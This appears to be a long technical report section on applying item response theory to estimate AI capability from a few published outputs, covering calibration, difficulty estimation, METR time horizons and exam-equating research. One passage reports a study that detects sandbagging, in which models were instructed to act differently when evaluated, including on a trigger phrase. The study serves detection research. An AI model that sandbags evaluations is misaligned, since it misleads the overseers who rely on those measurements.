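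Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, chose different questions for each model. They calibrated six benchmarks on the answers of 102 language models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points in each model's training. After each answer, their method updates its estimate of the model's ability and selects the next question with the highest Fisher information at that estimate. To check the results, they used a model's performance on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same kind of capability. The table gives the average error in predicted rank, so lower is better.

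| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, raw accuracy | Random questions, IRT ability | Chosen questions, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

An outsider with a few calibrated outputs can at best expect the results in the middle column, where knowing the difficulty and discrimination of ten questions reduced the error from 20.0 to 14.1. But choosing the questions also helped, and ten chosen questions did slightly better than a hundred random ones.

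The earlier methods also predicted rank fairly well, with errors of 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks (100 questions per benchmark) and 8.7 for metabench (143 on average), but their scores were noisy. From one training checkpoint to the next, tinyBenchmarks scores varied about 50% more than raw accuracy on 100 random questions did, whereas adaptive testing cut this variation by more than two-thirds.

Some of the benefit of choosing questions comes from avoiding bad ones. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Adaptive testing can also stop once the standard error is small enough. Hofmann and colleagues set this threshold at the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. One model needed about 20 questions to reach it early in training and more than 80 midway through.

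Choosing questions adaptively helps less as tests get longer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. On three of them, ten adaptive questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

These tests mostly predict results on the same or closely related benchmarks, but an outsider usually wants to know what a system can do on tasks unlike the published ones. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each of 20 trials, they calibrated the questions on 55 models, asked the other ten a few questions, and predicted their scores on tasks that none of those questions came from. After 16 adaptively chosen questions, the average error across 112 such tasks was below seven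 percentage points.

Increasing the number of questions from 16 to 128 helped surprisingly little, and the average error was still between five and six points. If the error had come only from the small sample, eight times as many questions would have cut it by almost two-thirds. Some of the remaining error is noise in the scores that the researchers were predicting, and some probably comes from skills that the sampled questions didn't measure. It was easier to predict a model's score on new questions from a single task it had already been tested on. The error there fell from 5.4 points with 16 questions to 3.4 with 128.

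WILD consists mainly of short tasks with clear answers, so results on it are weak evidence about long proofs or agent work. The main analysis also left out models that reason at length before answering. A small check on 16 tasks with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy.

Published outputs from an unreleased system tend to be answers to hard questions, while most calibrated questions are easier, so it would be useful to know whether ability measured on easy questions predicts success on hard ones. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, studied this with 6,612 saved versions of small language models and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They split each benchmark into an easy part and a hard part and estimated ability from the easy part alone. These estimates, combined with the calibrated difficulties of the hard questions,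 closely predicted how scores on the hard part would grow with the computing power used in training. Ability measured on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, also predicted results on the harder ARC Challenge.

The largest of these models had one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The difficulty estimates for the hard questions came from other models' answers. When Truong and colleagues used 50 questions per benchmark to predict which training data would produce the best larger model, the method also failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They say this happened because the questions within each benchmark were too similar in difficulty and discrimination to separate the models.

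In a smaller experiment, the same researchers predicted the effect of repeated attempts. They estimated each of 12 models' abilities, then calculated the chance P of solving each question in one attempt and the chance of solving it within k attempts, 1 − (1 − P)^k. With only 50 samples per question, this method was more accurate than using the raw success rates for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. However, it requires knowing the model's ability and the number of attempts, and an outsider who sees only the final successes doesn't know either.

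### Calibration with too few models

All of these methods depend on good calibration, which is difficult with many questions and few AI models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues studied this problem by simulation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), so that they could compare every estimate with the true value. They based the question properties and ability distributions on six widely used benchmarks, generated answers under three IRT models, and compared four fitting methods across 18,000 conditions.

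Two of the methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, are well established in human testing. The other two, variational inference and a neural network, scale more easily to large tables. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed this type of network in *Lost in Benchmarks* after finding that leaderboards were inconsistent with one another and separated the top models poorly. Jiang and colleagues found that the first two methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The other two still ran, but could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when the set of models was small or their abilities did not follow a normal distribution.

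Both conditions are common in AI evaluation. The distribution of abilities in a set of models may be skewed, clustered or have several peaks, partly because many models are variants of the same few originals. An evaluator who calibrates thousands of questions on a few dozen related models may therefore get a fit that runs without errors but still ranks the models incorrectly.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unstable calibration can be on real data. They randomly split their models into two halves, calibrated the questions on each half separately, and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, these questions kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half. Some of them had perfectly separated the models in the first half by luck, which pushes the estimated discrimination towards infinity. When the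 researchers added priors that penalize extreme values, the figure rose to 68%.

Overestimating an item's discrimination makes ability estimates look more precise than they are. If the true discrimination is 28% of the fitted value, the true information at the item's difficulty is about 8% of the calculated value. The real standard error is then about 3.6 times the reported one.

Takayama and Shimizu cite the simulations by Jiang and colleagues and offer a partial remedy. Some models report a probability for each option on a multiple-choice question. Ordinary scoring marks a model right whether it gives the correct option 55% or 99%, although 99% shows much more certainty. Takayama and Shimizu use these probabilities as fractional responses between 0 and 1 and fit them together with right-or-wrong answers.

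In simulations, having models report probabilities made better use of a limited number of models. Starting from 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 that reported probabilities improved the calibration slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. The original models' ability estimates improved only modestly, because those models had not answered any more questions. When the sample consisted of models that reported probabilities, adding a few with right-or-wrong answers at first made the calibration worse, because the method gives the noisier answers equal weight.

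Truong and colleagues found a much larger gain in a simulation of the Rasch model. Accurately calibrating 100 questions took only two models that reported probabilities, compared with at least 64 that gave right-or-wrong answers. But the simulated probabilities were within about 0.01 of their true values, and a probability that precise gives the gap between ability and difficulty almost directly. Real models will probably deviate more from the Rasch formula.

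Neither simulation fully resolves the concerns of Jiang and colleagues, because both drew the models' abilities from a normal distribution. They address the shortage of models but don't test the skewed and clustered distributions. Many closed models don't report probabilities, and published proofs don't include them, so fractional responses usually can't add information about the unreleased system, though they can help calibrate the questions.

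The two kinds of response may also measure slightly different things, which would help explain why Takayama and Shimizu's two data sources gave different ability estimates. For the 22 models in both sources, the right-or-wrong answers tended to give the higher estimate. Much of the difference disappeared in the aggregate scores when Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into answers by taking each model's most likely option.

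### Response patterns that do not fit

A total score can hide a strange pattern of answers. On a test with five easy items (difficulty −2) and five hard ones (difficulty 2), the Rasch model assigns an estimated ability of 0 to a system that solves all five easy items and no hard ones, and the same estimate to a system that does the reverse. But a system with ability 0 would produce the first pattern 28% of the time and the second about once in 1.7 billion attempts.

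Person-fit statistics measure how surprising a record is. The most common one, l_z, is the log-likelihood of the observed answers at the estimated ability, minus its expected value under the model, divided by its standard deviation. For the two records above, l_z is 1.2 and −8.6. A strongly negative value means the system failed items it should have solved, solved items it should have failed, or both.

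In human testing, such patterns can be signs of cheating or carelessness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately behaving differently during an evaluation. They gave models 196 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, on which refusing counts as a success. In a hidden instruction, they told the models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every request in some runs, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

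The researchers set the threshold so that the statistic would wrongly flag 10% of normal models. At that threshold, it flagged 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. A model that becomes more cautious on everything looks much like a genuinely more cautious model, so its answers still fit the scale.

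To catch uniform sandbagging, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared a model's ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate for the same model. This caught 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of runs of every type. An unreleased system usually has no such earlier estimate. The experiment also used models that followed an instruction to sandbag, and a model trained to evade detection could be harder to catch.

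Ten outputs can reveal only extreme patterns. In the example with five easy and five hard items, a system that fails one easy item and solves one hard item has an l_z of −0.8, which is unremarkable. A system with ability 0 would produce at least two such unexpected results 34% of the time and at least four 2% of the time.

Even a clear misfit doesn't show what caused it. The system may have seen the hard questions in training, the answer key may be wrong, or the system may be a specialist whose strengths don't follow the general order of difficulty. If a developer publishes only successes on hard tasks, the results contain no failures on easy tasks for the statistic to detect.

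### One scale or several

A specialist's answers can fit the scale poorly because the scale assumes a single ability. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations should rest on a theory of capability, notes that ability in IRT is a parameter of a particular statistical model. The case for a single scale therefore depends on how well that model describes real answers.

The strongest rejection of the idea that a single ability can order the models comes from Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to the answers of 112 language models on ten benchmarks and allowed discrimination to be negative. Many questions had a discrimination near or below zero, which means that abler models were no more likely, or were less likely, to solve them. Stronger models also often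 missed questions that weaker ones had solved.

The second observation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because IRT predicts only the probability of success, so a stronger model can fail questions that a weaker one solves. Suppose one system's ability equals the difficulty of a set of questions and another's is one logit higher. The stronger system has a 73% chance of solving each question, so it should miss 27% of those the weaker one solved, even if a single scale describes both perfectly. Questions with negative discrimination are a more serious problem, although some may have wrong answer keys. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination questions were mislabelled.

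Other studies find one dominant ability and several smaller ones. In WILD, a single factor explains almost 70% of the variation in the models' answers, and a standard test supports keeping up to three factors. Krumdick and colleagues modeled performance using a general ability plus additional ones. When they selected all the questions in advance, their statistical model predicted scores on new tasks no better than a single scale until it had about 32 answers. With only ten outputs, a single scale may therefore predict about as well as the more realistic model, even if it is too simple.

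A single scale works much worse when the tests reward opposing behaviour. Across the eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variation in ability and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench tended to do worse on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests, so adding the two scores would hide the trade-off.

Adding more scales also makes the results depend on which tests the researchers include. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), analysed the answers of 100 models to over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using the benchmarks' labels. It repeatedly found two abilities, general reasoning and safety. But ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, and Ai2 notes that a different selection could produce different abilities. The method correctly predicted whether a model would get an unseen question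 right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method based on the model's average score on the benchmark. The plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their performance on random unseen questions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can also be built with one scale or four. The four-scale version gives each AI system, and each of several groups of people, separate scores for fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left out of the fit much better than the single-scale version does.

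Fitting several abilities also requires assumptions that the single scale doesn't. The average system or group of people had only about six benchmark scores, which filled 6% of the table, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The fits agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on the previous one. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently on the agentic scale. Nobody had run the older question-answering tests on the newest models, so those models' positions on the question-answering scale came from the assumptions.

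Each of those six scores summarized performance on a whole benchmark, and ten separate outputs contain far less information. An evaluator with ten proofs could still estimate mathematical ability and leave other abilities unknown. That narrower estimate would be much easier to defend than a general capability score.

### Tasks that the evaluator did not choose

In every experiment with real models, the researchers chose the questions and had other models' answers to them. The closest they came to an outsider's position was scoring a random set of calibrated questions, but a developer is unlikely to choose at random what to publish. Suppose a system tries 20 matched items and solves ten, and its developer publishes only those ten. Even if the evaluator knows exactly how difficult each published item is, the lower bound for a perfect record would put the system's chance of success on such items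 at 74% or more, when the true figure is 50%.

The experiments also provide little evidence about systems stronger than every model in the calibration set. Hofmann and colleagues warn that questions no calibration model has solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the scale can't distinguish a slightly harder question from a vastly harder one. Because such questions make fitting numerically unstable, Krumdick and colleagues remove them first. An open problem that no earlier system has solved falls into this group, and it is also the kind of task a developer is likely to publish. To place it on the scale, an evaluator has to judge its difficulty in some other way, such as from its text or how long people have worked on it.

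## Judging how hard an uncalibrated task was

When nobody has tested other systems on a task, an evaluator can estimate its difficulty in four main ways: predict it from the task's text, rate what the task demands, estimate how long a skilled person would need, or run other systems on it afterwards. Any error in the difficulty estimate carries over to the estimate of the unknown system's ability.

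### How errors in difficulty affect the ability estimate

Suppose a system solves ten tasks out of ten, and the evaluator judges each task's difficulty to be 3 logits. A perfect record on ten equally difficult tasks puts ability at least 1.05 logits above their difficulty, at 95% confidence, so the evaluator concludes that the system's ability is at least 4.05. If the true difficulty is 2, the correct lower bound is 3.05. The probability of success in the Rasch model depends only on ability minus difficulty (θ − b), so misjudging every difficulty by one logit shifts the ability estimate by one logit in the same direction.

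More outputs of the same kind do not correct this error. A hundred successes out of a hundred imply that ability is at least 3.5 logits above difficulty. The evaluator would then report a lower bound of 6.5 when the correct bound is 5.5, which is still one logit too high. The evaluator could not detect the mistake from the answers, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Errors in judging difficulty do less harm when they vary independently from task to task than when all the tasks share them. If a system solves about half of ten tasks, the sampling error in its estimated capability is 0.63 logits. Independent misjudgments of each task's difficulty, with a standard deviation of one logit, raise the total error only to about 0.7 because they partly cancel. A single misjudgment of the same size shared by all ten tasks raises it to about 1.2. With a thousand tasks, the total error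 falls below 0.1 if the misjudgments are independent, but stays at about 1 if they are shared. The bias of a method for judging difficulty on the kind of task in question therefore matters more than its accuracy on any single task.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

Ordinary calibration needs many systems' answers to every new question. Truong and colleagues developed a cheaper method called amortized calibration, which learns from existing answers how a question's text relates to its difficulty:

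1. Collect many systems' answers to a large bank of questions.
2. Add a short description of the dataset to each question and feed the text to a language model, which converts it into an embedding (here, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text).
3. Fit a formula that predicts difficulty from the embedding. In the simpler version, researchers first calibrate the questions in the usual way, then choose the formula whose predictions come closest to those difficulties. In the joint version, they fit the formula and the systems' abilities together, so as to make the observed answers as probable as possible.
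4. For a new question, compute the embedding and apply the formula. No system has to answer the question.

On questions left out of the fitting, the predicted difficulties accounted for right and wrong answers about as well as ordinary calibration did, and they gave ability estimates of similar quality. This comparison doesn't show how many logits off a typical prediction is. In a related experiment, Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, and they report a gap of 0.15 between the requested difficulty and the formula's prediction for the new question. That gap doesn't test the formula against real answers.

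An outsider's tasks usually come from a source that was not used to fit the formula. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested this case on 5,230 agent tasks from 17 benchmarks. Their predictor combined embeddings with other features, such as how uncertain small language models were about each successive word of a reasoned analysis of the task. When the predictor was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the difficulties fitted to agents' results (1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation). On a benchmark left out of training, the correlation fell to 0.23. In a similar test, the predictor picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

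Even these figures cover only part of what an outsider needs, because Krsteski and Meyer rescaled difficulty within each benchmark. Their predictor ranks the tasks in a benchmark but doesn't estimate how hard the benchmark is as a whole. All the benchmark's tasks share any error in that overall difficulty, so more outputs can't reduce it.

A simpler approach is to ask a language model how hard a question is. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, tried this on 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, whose official difficulties come from students' answers. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 rated the questions from 1 to 10, using up to eight styles of prompt. The best rank correlation with the official difficulties was 0.37. Giving every question the average difficulty produced a root-mean-square error of 1.19 points, and no model did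 better. The closest model's error was 1.40, but its rank correlation was only 0.10, so it came that close mostly by keeping its ratings near the average.

All ten models also rated the questions too easy on average, most of them by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three. On this scale 1.5 points equal one unit of the exam's difficulty parameter, so o3 was off by about two units. Because the error was nearly uniform across questions, Brant and colleagues could largely remove it by adding a constant learned from questions of known difficulty, which cut o3's typical error from 3.5 points to 1.8 without changing its ranking of the questions. An evaluator judging ten research problems can't learn such a constant without similar problems of known difficulty, and has none. Newer models may rate difficulty better, but they would need the same check.

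### Rating what a task demands

An evaluator can rate a task on several demand scales, such as the specialist knowledge and the amount of reasoning it requires, instead of making one overall judgment. A formula fitted to calibrated tasks then converts the ratings into a difficulty in logits. The same written criteria can apply to a school exercise and to an open problem, so the evaluator can rate a task that no system has solved. The conversion into logits is less reliable, because it extends the formula beyond the tasks used to fit it.

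In *Agent psychometrics*, a language model graded coding tasks on 15 features, including how much domain knowledge each task required and how easily someone could verify the result. The model also received the reference solution, the tests and the state of the code. The table compares these ratings with embeddings. Each figure is the share of pairs of one successful and one failed attempt in which the successful attempt had the higher predicted chance of success.

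| Source of the difficulty estimate | New tasks from four familiar benchmarks | Two unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (average success rates only) | 66–73% | 57–64% |
| Embeddings | 75–82% | 67–72% |
| Ratings of demands | 74–84% | 70–74% |
| Agents' actual results | 92–95% | 91% |

These percentages look better than they are, because the two attempts in a pair can come from different agents, and knowing which agent is stronger already helps. Krsteski and Meyer scored 71.5% on this measure in their own data after giving every task the same difficulty. The first row is therefore a fairer baseline than 50%. On the familiar benchmarks, the ratings gave between 30% and 54% of the improvement over that baseline that actual results would have given. On the unseen benchmarks, some of the improvement comes from accounting for the harness, which the baseline ignores.

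Seeing the solution helped on some benchmarks. On GSO, a set of tasks about making programs run faster, ratings based on the problem statement alone scored 71%, and ratings based on everything scored 77%. An evaluator with a published proof also has the solution, but seeing it could bias the rating downwards, since a proof that is short and easy to follow may have been very hard to find.

### Using the time a skilled person needs

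The research nonprofit METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates this time for each task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts each AI agent's chance of success from it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the data behind the curve. Typically about four attempts by software engineers go into a task's human time, which is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the measurements were otherwise unusable, so METR used an expert's value instead. For a task with human time t, the curve is

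log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects the strength of the system, and β is the number of logits it loses each time the human time doubles. The logarithm of human time replaces a calibrated difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the system succeeds half the time, so the log-odds are 0 and t = 2^(α/β). For example, if α = 4, β = 0.5 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same system would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 37 minutes. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and the time the AI takes isn't part of the calculation.

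With these numbers, an expert who estimates four weeks for a one-week task overestimates its difficulty by two doublings, or one logit. Errors of this size seem likely for research problems. An open problem has no measured completion time, and the years it has stayed open indicate difficulty only if skilled people were working on it.

METR's original data showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

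In METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One cause was already visible in METR's *February 2026 progress report*, which notes that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the set contained few very long tasks, that the human times for these were more often guesses, and that the best models were close to solving everything in the set. Even with full access, a fixed set of tasks and a record of every attempt, an evaluator could not estimate the horizon to within a factor of ten.

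Tasks that can't be checked automatically are another difficulty. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So when a task depends on judgment, the time it takes a person may be a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed.

Nguyen and Fithian tested how well human time predicts difficulty by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve and let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A system whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although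 both increases are tenfold. *BRIDGE* (2026), which converts difficulties fitted to models' answers into human times, uses a straight line throughout and would miss the flat stretch.

For hard published results, the lack of data on very long tasks matters more than the flat stretch. The longest tasks in the analysis took people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the relation should keep its shape beyond that. The relation is also weaker in some fields than in others. They cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding, and another group's similar finding for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In their more varied collection, Krsteski and Meyer found a rank correlation of only about 0.42 between fitted difficulty and human time, among tasks with recorded times. If someone estimates that a proof would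 take an expert three months, converting that time into a difficulty is therefore uncertain both because the estimate may be wrong and because nobody has fitted the curve for tasks that long.

### Running other systems on the same task

An evaluator can also give the task to public systems whose abilities are already known. This measures the task's difficulty for AI directly and on the same scale as those systems' abilities, which addresses the shared error that the other methods leave. If a public model with an ability of 2 succeeds in 30% of its attempts, the log-odds are −0.85, so the difficulty is 2 − (−0.85) = 2.85. The public systems need a harness and budget similar to the unknown system's, because otherwise the result partly reflects those differences.

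Attempts by several AI systems are much better evidence of a task's difficulty than many attempts by one. In METR's data, when a system attempted a task repeatedly, the results were all successes or all failures 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen only about 60% of the time if attempts were independent and followed the standard curve. Some systems are evidently better or worse at particular tasks than a single measure of ability would predict, and repeated attempts by the same system don't average this out.

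The method becomes unreliable once the answer is public, because a comparison model may have seen the solution in training or may find it on the web. If this raises the model's success rate from 30% to 90%, the estimated difficulty drops from 2.85 to −0.2. The evaluator would underestimate the original system by three logits, even though every measurement was accurate. A published solution also shows that the problem can be solved, which the original system may not have known.

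Comparing a task's observed difficulty with the difficulty predicted from its text might expose such leaks. Krsteski and Meyer give the example of a SWE-bench Verified task that OpenAI had discussed as a case of contamination, meaning that models had seen the task or its answer in training. Agents solved it 72% of the time, and it was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. A leak would make a task easier than predicted, but a predictor with a rank correlation of 0.4 will often miss by more than this on ordinary tasks, so the gap is weak evidence of a leak.

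A safer approach is to use models whose training ended before the solution appeared, with web access switched off. These older models may fail every time. Ten independent failures by a model with an ability of 2 are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, so they show only that the task's difficulty is at least about 3.05. Even so, if this bound holds for each of ten tasks, and an unreleased system solved all ten on its first attempts with no other tasks left unreported, the system's ability is at least about 4.1.

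## What testing and rating people has shown

An evaluator who rates an AI system from published outputs has to compare it with systems that did different tasks for different judges. Exam boards have had the same problem with people for much longer. *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (Patterson, 2013) traces exams with a choice of questions back to Oxford in 1858. Researchers studying such exams, long practical tasks and graders usually had more complete data than an outsider has about an AI system. Chess researchers have estimated players' strength from the records of their games alone.

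### Exams that let candidates choose their questions

On an earlier version of the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, American high school students chose three of five long problems to answer. There were ten possible combinations, so the students in effect took ten different tests. Comparing their scores requires equating, or adjusting for differences in difficulty between tests.

Suppose a group of equally able students chooses between questions A and B, and half choose each. Of the students who chose B, 50% solve it. The exam board doesn't know how the others would have done on B. The success rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the others would have solved it, to 75%, if all of them would have. The difficulty of B could therefore be anywhere from 1.1 logits above the students' ability to 1.1 logits below it.

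When students choose which exam questions to answer, standard equating assumes that those who avoided a question would have done as well on it as equally able students who chose it. The exam can't test this assumption, because the students who avoided a question left no answers to it. A compulsory section would show how able the two groups are, but not how they would have done on the questions they avoided. Wainer and colleagues (1994), in *How Well Can We Compare Scores on Test Forms*, used item response theory (IRT) to examine the chemistry exam and described the missing answers as nonignorable, meaning that the reason they are missing may be related to what they would have been. *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* warns that choice can seriously bias IRT estimates and that the problem still had no satisfactory solution.

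In *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, Wang and colleagues (1993) asked 213 students who took the chemistry exam to choose among several multiple-choice questions, then had them answer all of them to obtain the answers that would otherwise be missing. According to Patterson, the students answered 20 questions and stated a preference within three pairs. In one pair, question 12 was much harder than question 11, yet the students who preferred question 12 did better on question 11.

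Wang and colleagues conclude that a test with choice can be fair only when the choice is unnecessary because the questions are equally hard for every candidate. Otherwise, a fair adjustment depends on answers that an ordinary exam doesn't collect. Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998), in *Problem choice by test takers*, found that scores on Oregon's state assessment differed according to which of two long problems students had picked. They concluded that high-stakes decisions would require some form of equating.

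Most students are fairly good at choosing the question they will do better on. Patterson describes an experiment by Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang in which students picked which of two essay topics they would do better on, then wrote on both. Depending on the topic, between 61% and 92% of them scored higher on the one they had picked. In another experiment by Powers and Bennett, people who chose a question scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher on it than people assigned to it.

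These experiments probably understate the effect of a developer's choice, because the students had to choose before answering, while a developer can look at the results first. If the quality of a system's answers follows a normal distribution, the better of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the system's mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. (These are standard deviations of one system's answers, so the comparison with the students is rough.)

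Letting candidates choose their questions can also distort the calibration. Patterson simulated an exam in which stronger candidates recognized and chose the easier of two questions, while the others could not tell which was easier. The statistical model recovered the properties of the questions and graders well when everyone chose at random, but its estimates had serious errors when the choice depended on ability. Collections of AI results could have the same problem if developers tend to report the benchmarks on which their models do well.

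Thissen and Wainer (1992) argue in *Choosing* that knowing only which questions candidates chose may measure proficiency as reliably as marking their answers. This requires many candidates who chose from the same known list, so that the researcher can learn how choices vary with ability. An outsider assessing an AI system rarely knows which tasks the company could have published, and no other company chose from the same list.

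Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, describe how to include choice in a test with extra work. The main step is to collect answers from an unselected sample of fully motivated examinees. This is easier with AI than with students, since an evaluator can run public models on every published task, but their answers don't reveal which other tasks the unreleased system failed. (When users decide what to ask an AI, they introduce yet another kind of choice.)

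### Performance tasks and portfolios

A few long tasks can be a poor guide to ability, even when nobody chooses them, because a pupil who does well on one science experiment may do badly on the next. Generalizability theory treats a score as one draw from all the scores a person could have received with other tasks, graders and occasions. Researchers use it to estimate how much tasks, graders and occasions each contribute to the variation in scores, and then to predict how reliable a score would be with more tasks or graders.

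Shavelson, Baxter and Gao (1993) applied generalizability theory to performance assessments in elementary school mathematics and science. They found that variation from task to task was the largest source of measurement error, and that a reliable score needed many tasks.

The mathematics explains why extra graders can't replace extra tasks. Let V be the variance in true ability between people. Let T be the variance that arises because each person is unusually good at some tasks and unusually bad at others, and G the variance from a grader's errors on a single piece of work. If everyone does the same n tasks and r independent graders mark each piece, then

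reliability = V / (V + (T + G/r)/n)

A reliability of 1 means that the scores contain no error. For example, if V = 1, T = 3 and G = 0.5, one task with one grader has a reliability of 0.22, and using ten graders raises it only to 0.25. Using ten tasks with one grader each raises it to 0.74, and reaching 0.8 takes 14 tasks. If each person does a different random set of tasks, differences in the tasks' difficulty also add to the error. When those differences have a variance of 1, ten tasks give a reliability of only 0.69, and reaching 0.8 takes 18 tasks.

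Repeated attempts in METR's data showed that AI systems also have strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks, so a hundred attempts at one task are a poor substitute for new tasks. An evaluator with access to a model can easily give it new tasks, because a model can do more in a day than a pupil can in a year. But the formula assumes that the tasks were drawn at random from a defined domain, which isn't true of published outputs.

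Those outputs are more like a portfolio, in which a pupil submits a selection of work. Wainer and Thissen conclude that portfolios can't be statistically equated, because each person can in effect take a different test. A larger portfolio averages out more of the variation between tasks but doesn't remove the bias from choosing the best pieces, so an evaluator with 50 hand-picked proofs could get a more precise estimate that is still far too high.

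### Graders of differing severity

The error variance G treats a grader's mistakes as random, but some graders are consistently harsher than others. John Linacre's many-facet Rasch model adds the grader's severity to the Rasch formula. For work marked on a scale of several grades, it is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − b − r − t(k)

Here P(k) is the chance that the grader awards grade k, and P(k − 1) is the chance of the grade just below. As before, θ is ability and b is the task's difficulty, but r now stands for the grader's severity. The last term, t(k), is how hard it is to get from grade k − 1 to grade k. When graders mark work only as right or wrong, the model reduces to log-odds = θ − b − r.

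Severity can matter more than the question does. In *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model*, 55 raters used a 22-question survey to assess six candidates for chief resident, a leadership post for trainee doctors. The raters' severity ran from −2.17 to 2.26 logits, while the questions' difficulty ran only from −0.74 to 0.62. Suppose a rater of severity 0 would be equally likely to give a candidate either of two neighbouring grades. Between those two grades, the most lenient rater would choose the higher one 90% of the time and the most severe rater 9% of the time. (Five raters gave the top mark throughout, and the analysis reduced their weight to a minimum.)

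Differences in severity can persist when a board does the marking. *Consistency Analysis of Assessment Boards in University Entrance Examinations in Spain* estimated that the boards marking Valencian language were on average 0.71 logits more severe at one university than at another. A student with a 50% chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring grades at the more lenient university would have a 33% chance at the more severe one.

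To estimate graders' severity, the model needs their work to overlap. If grader A marks one group of candidates and grader B marks another, low marks from A could mean that A is severe or that A's candidates are weaker, even if all the candidates answered the same questions. The same ambiguity arises with a system and its prompter. It can be resolved if A and B both mark some of the same candidates, or if other graders connect them through a chain of shared candidates. Assigning candidates to graders at random also works, because it makes the two groups equally able on average.

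Even with this overlap, the estimates are only relative. If every grader is too lenient by the same amount, the model overestimates the candidates' ability or underestimates the difficulty of the tasks.

The basic model also assumes that each grader's severity stays constant. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* lets severity change over time. Patterson cites a study by Gee in which students earned higher marks on the topics that fewer of them chose. Gee suggested that reading so many essays on the popular topics had frustrated the graders and made them harsher.

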